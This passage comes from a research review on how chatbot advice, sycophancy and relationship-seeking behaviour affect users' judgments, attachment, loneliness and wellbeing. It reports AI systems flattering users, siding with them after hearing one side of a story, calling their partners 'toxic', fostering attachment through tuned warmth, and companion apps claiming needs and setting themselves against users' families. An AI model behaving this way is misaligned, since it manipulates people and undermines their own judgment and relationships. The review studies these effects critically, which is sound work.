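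Chatbots do well when people judge advice by how good it looks. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) took 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline and compared highly rated human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges had experience giving advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counsellors, and did not know who had written each reply. They ranked both models above even the top-rated human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

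Expert judges rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. But Kumar and colleagues had removed distressing posts, and the judges predicted long-term benefit without learning whether anyone's life improved, which is a poor substitute for measuring it. Luettgau's team did follow people up, and found no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies.

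### What could explain the different results

The clearest disagreement, between the *Science* experiments and the economists' experiment, comes largely from what each compared. In the *Science* experiments, people became more convinced that they were right after using an agreeable AI than after using a less agreeable one. In the economists' experiment, the more agreeable of two chatbots also left people more attached to their initial view, by about 0.18 standard deviations. But only that experiment also compared a chatbot with no chatbot. In that comparison, the ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved people away from their leanings because its useful information outweighed its flattery.

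The same may not be true of a quarrel. In the economists' tasks, the participant's first message described the decision, so the chatbot could work out considerations on both sides. When Dana complains about Chris, she leaves out many of the best reasons to stay, such as that he nursed her after an operation, so the chatbot can't remind her of them. It could ask about his side or suggest that he may have had reasons, but an agreeable chatbot seems less likely to do so. Sycophancy may therefore do more harm when the chatbot hears only one side, because fewer opposing considerations come up.

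Personal stakes could make people more or less open to advice. A person has little reason to defend a first guess about a tax bill, and may welcome a correction. After a quarrel, people want to have been in the right, so they may welcome praise more and dismiss criticism more easily. But people also know their own lives well, which may make them rely less on advice. The agreeable replies had less effect on people discussing their own conflicts than on people imagining someone else's. The effect was roughly half to two-thirds as large on feeling in the right, and a third to a half as large on willingness to make repairs. This could be because people discussing their own conflicts knew more about what had happened, because the conflicts were in the past and they had already made up their minds, or because a live conversation differs from a fixed reply.

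The best-supported conclusion is that someone in Dana's position will be less willing to apologise after talking to a chatbot that takes her side than after talking to one that criticises her. It is not yet known whether an ordinary chatbot would leave her less willing than if she had asked nobody. The eight-week trial outlined earlier could help settle this if researchers added a deliberately critical chatbot and asked participants, a week after each session, whether they had apologised or tried to put things right.

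## What happens over weeks and months of use

Most experiments so far lasted a single conversation, whereas Dana might bring every quarrel to the same chatbot for months. Several trials have followed people who talked to a chatbot repeatedly over periods of five days to five weeks. The trials described here measured whom people want to ask for advice, how attached they become to the AI, how satisfied they are with other people, and how they feel. These outcomes are related to value priorities, but none of the trials reports measuring the priorities themselves.

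Ibrahim and colleagues use "self-enhancement", one of their main outcomes, to mean the habit of rating oneself above the average person, not Schwartz's group of values of the same name.

Changes in these outcomes affect how far advice can shift someone's values, though they aren't value shifts themselves. If Dana stops discussing Chris with her sister, nobody is left to question the chatbot's picture of him. Its advice might then keep pushing her in the same direction, and Bardi and Goodwin expect lasting value change when that happens.

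### Whom people turn to

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped modern technology) or anything they liked. They also assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

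*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Yaoxi Shi and colleagues, analyses the same 981 people, so the two papers count as one trial. Participants could say they would talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI (start, end) | Would choose a human (start, end) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
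| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4%, 31.9% | 82.1%, 76.5% |

People's preferences seem to have changed because they talked with the chatbot about personal matters, not just because they had a month of practice with it. Those who stuck to non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences.

However, the two groups differed at the start despite random assignment: 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed 981, excluding many who missed tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little, so different topics may have retained different kinds of people. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which helps but can't account for differences that nobody measured.

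Their shorter experiments compared AI with human company. Participants chose whether to tell an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience, but the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Of the 944 people analysed, 70% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This was true even of people who had first chosen a human. The AI also got better ratings than the human partners, but mainly from people who had originally wanted an AI. Since the alternative was a stranger, we can't tell from these results whether Dana would choose an AI over her sister.

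Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Over three weeks, the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. They still preferred the people close to them, but the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

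The difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks, so it doesn't seem to have built up gradually from session to session. The group without AI answered surveys only at the beginning and end, so the study didn't measure how such preferences drift from week to week when people don't use a chatbot.

Sycophantic chatbots seem to attract people by offering the understanding and validation they normally want from other people. In one of the team's smaller studies, people considered understanding and validation much more important when talking with someone close than when talking with an AI, but wanted practical advice equally from both. In another, people rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one on understanding (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but its practical advice seemed no better.

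The team also let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled, for three turns each. More than half (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say this was because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, rather than because its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery, at least if they choose after a few minutes.

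The finding closest to values comes from an analysis of the advice's content, which showed that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused and less considerate advice than the others. People also reported stronger intentions to act on it. Someone who follows such advice every other night regularly practices putting themselves first. A values questionnaire could have shown whether this changes how much loyalty matters to them.

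**Personalised relationship advice.** *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no record of earlier conversations, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. The type of personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Everyone talked to an AI, so some of this change could come from people getting used to the study.

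Personalisation initially made people less willing to follow advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). On the first day, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so its instructions to personalise must have put people off.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that people ended the week more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts, and that comfort with human advisers fell in two of the three groups. The regression figures alone do not establish a fall, because they can be negative even when nobody's comfort changes. The regression predicts final comfort as 0.55 times starting comfort plus a fixed amount for each kind of adviser. Suppose people rate the chatbot 6 and friends 5, both before and after the week. Starting comfort accounts for only 0.55 of the one-point gap, and the other 0.45 appears as a figure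 of −0.45 for friends. The reported figure for friends was −0.62.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People whose chatbot had their questionnaire profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them, and perhaps more comfortable asking friends (0.25 points). The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a profile feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for human advice. If so, a companion app that remembers past conversations the way a friend does may be more likely to replace friends.

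### Attachment and dependence

Feeling a little sad when a conversation ends is a sign of attachment, and people feel much the same when a television series ends. Dependence means relying on an AI system, or missing it, to a degree that harms the person or displaces other support. The trials provide good evidence of attachment and much weaker evidence of dependence.

The most informative experiment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experiment varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with users, which it did by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in them.

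They did this with a **steering vector**. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, which makes the replies more relationship-seeking when the software adds it to the activations:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets how warmly the model behaves. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A multiplier is more complicated than a written instruction to be friendly, but it can be adjusted in even steps, and users can't talk the model out of it. In a separate test with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28.

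The trial used five doses. The researchers also randomly assigned people to either discuss emotional and personal topics or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

#### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to have it). The two usually go together, but a smoker may get little pleasure from cigarettes and still crave the next one.

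In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

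Wanting did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. The sadness grew over time, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People in all groups felt less understood as the weeks passed. Most effects were largest at a λ of 0.5, not far above the estimate for commercial models, but the warmest version put some people off.

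Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end, and 44% did. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which means roughly 28% did. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so those willing to sign up for a month of conversations may have been keener on AI to begin with, or the month may have made them attached.

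Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of the participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That percentage is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so we would expect about 28% to show both if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person developed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11. This pattern alone does not meet the definition of dependence, since someone can want a chatbot more and like it less without being harmed.

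The results on conversation topic may matter more for undue influence than those on friendliness. The researchers measured "reliance" by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they used its information or advice. In the first week, people who had emotional conversations scored 7.2 points higher than those who debated policy. In the fourth week, the gap was 10.1 points. This increase is one of the few signs in these trials that an effect on advice-seeking builds over time. The effect comes from talking about personal problems at all, so making the chatbot colder would not necessarily remove it.

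A smaller Microsoft study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), compared 89 people who used a commercial chatbot for social and emotional purposes for five weeks with 60 who used technology as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among the chatbot users. But the researchers had suggested befriending the chatbot as one of the activities, and they asked these users about their assigned chatbot but asked the other group about AI in general. A quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who felt nothing for the chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

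#### Heavy users

The MIT and OpenAI trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people dependent and lonely. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who spent the most time using it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

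The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the link with heavy use is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The March 2025 version of the paper reported small differences between the assigned conditions. For example, voice users were slightly less lonely and dependent than text users. A later version found no significant effects of the conditions.

The later result is also more reliable because the March analysis adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which the assigned condition affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Suppose the voice draws casual users into long chats, while only lonely people chat for long by text. Comparing people with equal chatting times would then make the voice seem better than text for loneliness even if it had no effect.

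Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study. Trust may lead to dependence, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence could equally have led to trust. Either way, the correlation matters for undue influence because the people most attached to the chatbot tended to be the most willing to believe it.

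### Satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could affect Dana's relationship with Chris without mentioning him, just by being easier to talk to. After three weeks, people who had used Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others, so any change was in how they felt about that time.

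People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction, which fits the idea that a chatbot that always understands makes friends seem disappointing. But the researchers did not control how understood people felt, and a bad month with friends might make someone both less satisfied and more likely to find the chatbot understanding by comparison.

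A one-session experiment with 592 people supports the same explanation. After discussing a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). If Dana feels by midnight that she has talked about her problem enough, she may not raise it with Chris in the morning.

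These effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks, which is a little surprising if isolation makes people vulnerable. But participants did not have to be in distress, and a general sample contains few people who have nobody to talk to.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people stop using AI altogether, which comparing two chatbots cannot show. The study randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and felt less lonely than the one-day group, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI.

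Most of these participants (84%) said they used AI most often for productivity, so flattery about their relationships can't explain much of the effect. Many said they asked people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, for example, may lead to a conversation about the weekend. However, participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable or made a special effort to be.

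The only companion chatbot trial covered here found no such displacement. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.42, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

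People who saw the companion as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a desire for connection leads people to see a chatbot as human, which then makes it more influential. The influence could also come first, since someone who notices that the chatbot has affected how they treat their family may conclude that it is more than a program. The effect on relationships could also be good, for example if a shy person practises a difficult conversation with a companion and then has it with a relative.

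### Loneliness and wellbeing

The benefits are clearest right after a conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding AI, though the advantage shrank over the month. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion on each day of a week-long study. Such relief has some value to a lonely person even if it lasts only a few hours.

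Lasting improvements are harder to find. After four weeks, relationship-seeking AI had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

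The emotional conversations may not have done harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no better or worse off and the policy group was slightly better off, so a month of discussing housing policy may have been mildly good for people. As with the goodbyes, though, this comparison is not randomised.

Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no difference in users' emotional wellbeing between their three chatbots. The advice trial by Luettgau's team also found no lasting benefit from a single conversation. For the general public, a few weeks of chatbot conversations therefore seem to have little effect on wellbeing, good or bad.

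#### Studies without random assignment

Observational studies can follow people for longer and include those who chose a companion app for themselves. The difficulty is deciding what caused what.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan et al., 2025) compared changes in the Reddit posts of people who used Replika and similar companions with changes in posts by similar people who did not. The users came to write more about other people and expressed more emotion and grief, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicide. In interviews with 15 users, some said the companion comforted them and let them practise social skills, while others worried about relying on it too much.

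Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 people repeatedly over twelve months. They found that people who turned to chatbots for company more than before tended to be lonelier later, and that people who became lonelier tended to turn to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could be reinforcing each other.

In the newest survey, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, the company asked its own Claude users about their life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships. 2,192 people answered in March and 624 of them again in September, and the company compared their answers with records of their use, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). How long people used Claude had almost no connection with their wellbeing. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that how deliberately they used it mattered more,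 and that this correlated most strongly with self-knowledge, at 0.36.

Over the six months, people's relationships did not change significantly. Their sense of capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12, and three times as much among those aged 18 to 24. The survey has no comparison group of people who don't use AI, so the decline may have other causes, such as a difficult job market. Only 28% of the original participants answered twice, so people who stopped using Claude because it was making them miserable are probably missing from the results.

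| Study | What went together | How AI use could be the cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Longer daily chats with more loneliness and dependence | Chatting replaces time with friends | People having a bad month have more to talk about |
| Yuan and colleagues | Starting to use a companion with more talk of grief, loneliness and suicide | The companion keeps attention on painful feelings, or helps people express them | A bereavement leads someone both to a companion and to writing about loss |
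| Folk and Dunn | More use for company with later loneliness, and the reverse | Chatbot company satisfies people just enough that they stop seeking friends | A break-up or a move causes months of loneliness and more chatting |
| Anthropic | Deliberate use with higher wellbeing | Choosing when to use AI protects people's time and relationships | People who are doing well find any habit easier to control |

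Folk and Dunn's design is the strongest of the four for showing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, because they measured the same people several times. But it cannot rule out a slow change in someone's life that affects both. Suppose Dana leaves Chris in March, starts talking to a chatbot every night in April, and is loneliest in July, when their friends invite only Chris on holiday. The chatbot use came before the worst of the loneliness, but the breakup led to both.

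#### People who may benefit most

Most of these trials recruited the general public, whose average wellbeing leaves limited room for improvement. People in serious distress might gain more. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with stopping them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include users who had died by suicide. But even if only a few of the 30 were right, an average wellbeing score would hide this benefit.

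A trial of a chatbot built for therapy gives stronger evidence. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Users' depression symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than those of people on the waiting list. Clinicians helped write Therabot's training conversations, and staff monitored its exchanges with users for signs of danger, so the result is weak evidence about companion apps with neither safeguard. People on a waiting list may also do worse than if they had sought help elsewhere.

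If a trial like this one included a values questionnaire, a change in people's answers could come from recovery rather than the chatbot's advice, since recovery may also change people's priorities in ordinary therapy. Comparing Therabot's users with people who recovered equally well under a human therapist would help separate the two effects.

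## What real and simulated conversations reveal

In most of these trials, researchers told people what to talk about. In ordinary use, people bring whatever is troubling them, and some are in crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

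### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. They rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these. The table lists the levels above "none" and the approximate rates Anthropic published.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
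|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot lets a small error pass (1 in 60) | It supports a questionable belief (1 in 245) | It confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgments | The user sometimes asks what it thinks is right (1 in 70) | She regularly asks it to judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | She trusts its moral judgment over her own (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | She asks for input on small decisions (1 in 47) | She hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | She hands over many, in several parts of her life (1 in 6,000) |

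If Claude told Dana that Chris secretly wants to break up with her, it could distort her beliefs. Telling her that he is a bad partner could distort her value judgments, and writing a break-up text that she sends at midnight could distort her actions.

The rating instructions for value judgments count a moral verdict that the chatbot reaches by itself, but not one that mainly agrees with the user's. So if Dana writes that Chris is selfish and Claude agrees, her conversation may score "none". Reassuring someone three times on the night she discovers an affair also scores "none". A single very confident answer about a major choice can reach "moderate", such as telling a student who wants to study art that his parents are right about engineering.

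The scale partly measures how often people ask for verdicts, not how much the answers influence them. Someone who asks eight times which car to buy gets a "mild" rating even if the chatbot never picks one. A chatbot that helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives scores "none". The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were told to do roughly this, and people's priorities still shifted, so the scale would miss that kind of influence.

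### How a model rated 1.5 million conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had almost nothing to do with the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on the three scales and on four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where it rated the potential for distortion moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that distortion had happened. It then wrote a short description of each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

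To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would do so for every conversation that wasn't severe.

Estimates for the rarest categories are the least reliable. One in 2,100 is about 700 of the 1.5 million conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 550 false severe ratings, and a check on 50 conversations can't tell whether its error rate was that low. The first filter made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that the figures are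 not precise estimates. It seems safe to conclude that severe cases are rare, but not that they are exactly three times as common for value judgments as for actions.

### Relationship conversations

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, the highest share of any topic. (Anthropic's description of the same chart gives a figure of about 9.5%.) The share was roughly 5% each for health and society, and less than 1% for software development.

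About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or a danger to the user's safety. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential for distortion. Conversation length may partly explain this link, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to mention a crisis and the chatbot more chances to pass judgment on it. The same model also rated both vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same text, so the link does not prove that distress makes people easier to lead.

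In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them. The users kept asking whether they were wrong or whether their partner loved them, and treated the answers as settled. Across all the moderate and severe cases involving value judgments, the most common problem was that Claude judged somebody's character. Nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it. The severity mostly stayed the same throughout these conversations, whereas distorted beliefs tended to grow as the user built on each confirmation.

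In another group, Claude wrote people's romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying.

Anthropic emphasises that users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for these answers and voluntarily gave up their judgment. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out undue influence, since the law also protects clients who ask their solicitor what to do.

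### Why a transcript rarely shows a change

Opus found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and signs of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%). Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Opus found no case in which someone's value judgments had actually become distorted.

That zero is nearly uninformative. The researchers had no confirmed case of this kind on which to test their instructions to the model. The instructions also relied on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation. Someone who is content with her new priorities expresses neither, so the model was least likely to detect the people whom the advice had changed most completely.

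A transcript also starts with the user's first message, so it doesn't record her priorities from the week before. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what the same person wrote a month later.

### What users and the preference model liked

Giving one of Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these shared conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than average.

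When there were signs that people had acted against their values, they rated the conversations below average. This is not very surprising, because regret was one of the signs, and people seldom give a thumbs up to something they regret. It is more troubling that people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average.

Few users leave ratings, and those who do may be unusual. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The models may have become worse, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or people may have stopped rating ordinary mistakes as the models made fewer of them.

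The researchers then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from sets of increasing size, up to all 32. If the preference model gave lower scores to replies that took over the user's judgment, those replies should have been selected less often as the sets grew. Their share of the selected replies hardly rose or fell.

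In one example, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, which by the usual formula predicts that about 73% of raters would prefer the first.

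The researchers' grader counted the first reply as disempowering, which is debatable, since a hungry person doesn't seem to lose anything by being told to eat a banana. The researchers also admit that the grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A preference model that ignores such phrases isn't necessarily harming users, though ignoring them would be more worrying when someone asks whether to leave her husband.

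### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines more ordinary conversations. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000, from 6% of the users sampled. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

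Another Claude model judged whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

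The 25% figure is consistent with the 8% in Sharma and colleagues' study. The 25% figure covers only people asking for advice and counts any sycophancy, while the 8% covers every conversation on the topic and counts only moderate and severe cases.

Anthropic attributes part of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to users arguing back, but pushback accounts for very little of it. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. An extra six percentage points of conversations with pushback, each nine points more likely to be sycophantic, would add only about half a point to the overall rate. A more plausible cause is that Claude hears only one side of the story, though the study didn't measure that effect separately.

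Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways users argue back, and used them to train its next models. It then tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and also improved on other topics. Other parts of the training changed at the same time, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new conversations caused the improvement.

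In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having looked for help elsewhere, including from friends, family or professionals. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are percentages of users, not conversations, and some users belong to more than one group.

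The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two groups contained about 1.2 million people each and the third 560,000. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. If the percentages have stayed the same, the first two groups now contain at least 1.35 million people each.

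OpenAI warns that small changes in its method could alter these estimates a great deal, and that any system sensitive enough to find such rare cases will also flag people who are fine. We also can't compare its 0.15% directly with Anthropic's one in 300, because OpenAI counts people while Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot thirty times a week and mentions suicide once counts as one person in OpenAI's figure, but as only one of thirty conversations in Anthropic's. Anthropic's category also covers other crises.

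These estimates describe people's condition but don't measure how the chatbot affected them. Someone planning suicide may have been planning it before opening the app. The figures do show that a chatbot at this scale routinely advises very vulnerable people.

### Fixed prompts

Companies can write or collect difficult conversations instead of waiting for them to happen. They can then stop each one at the user's last message, have a new model write the next reply, and have another model grade that reply against written rules. Because every model gets the same conversations, the scores are easy to compare.

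In OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, a reply passes if it does not break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test conversations are usually long, and many contain bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI reported that the pass rate for GPT-5's default version rose from 51% in August 2025 to 98% in October. It later reported pass rates of 94% and 96% for the two versions of GPT-5.2. On a separate set of spoken prompts, OpenAI reports 91% for its voice model GPT-Live-1 and 72% for an older voice model.

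OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety tests with difficult prompts, and did better than Sol on emotional reliance under the stricter rules for users under 18.

A chatbot could get a high score by encouraging Dana to see her friends, yet still tell her that Chris has never really loved her. Clinicians also saw a smaller improvement than the automatic test showed. They found 42% fewer bad replies about emotional reliance from the October GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, while failures on the automatic test fell from about half to a few per cent. Part of that gap may exist because the comparisons used different older models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's three mental health categories, so the right grade isn't obvious.

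Test scores and results in real use can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the emotional reliance test, but better in early measurements with live users. The test's prompts are close to a worst case, unlike most conversations.

### Simulated users

A fixed prompt tests one reply, but the companion app in the earlier example influenced Dana over a whole evening. To test long conversations, researchers can have a second model play the user, for example a widower who sleeps badly, wants to sell his house and gets annoyed if the chatbot suggests calling his brother. After twenty exchanges, a third model scores each of the chatbot's replies on whether it pressed him to decide, flattered him, or discouraged him from asking anyone else. The researchers can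 then repeat the conversation with a calmer widower or another chatbot.

HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al., 2025) uses simulated user questions to measure how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives. It covers six kinds of behaviour, including leaving important decisions to the user and not trying to manipulate the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score can hide the result that matters most for someone like Dana. The tested models are now more than a year old, and the ranking may well have changed.

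Test designers also have to think of a behaviour before they can measure it. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps described chatbots that claimed to have needs of their own. One woman said that after she wished her companion good morning and told him she loved him, he kept asking whether she really did. Another said that when her parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her. These are users' recollections, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But a test could easily count how often a chatbot makes the user responsible for its feelings or sets itself against the user's family.

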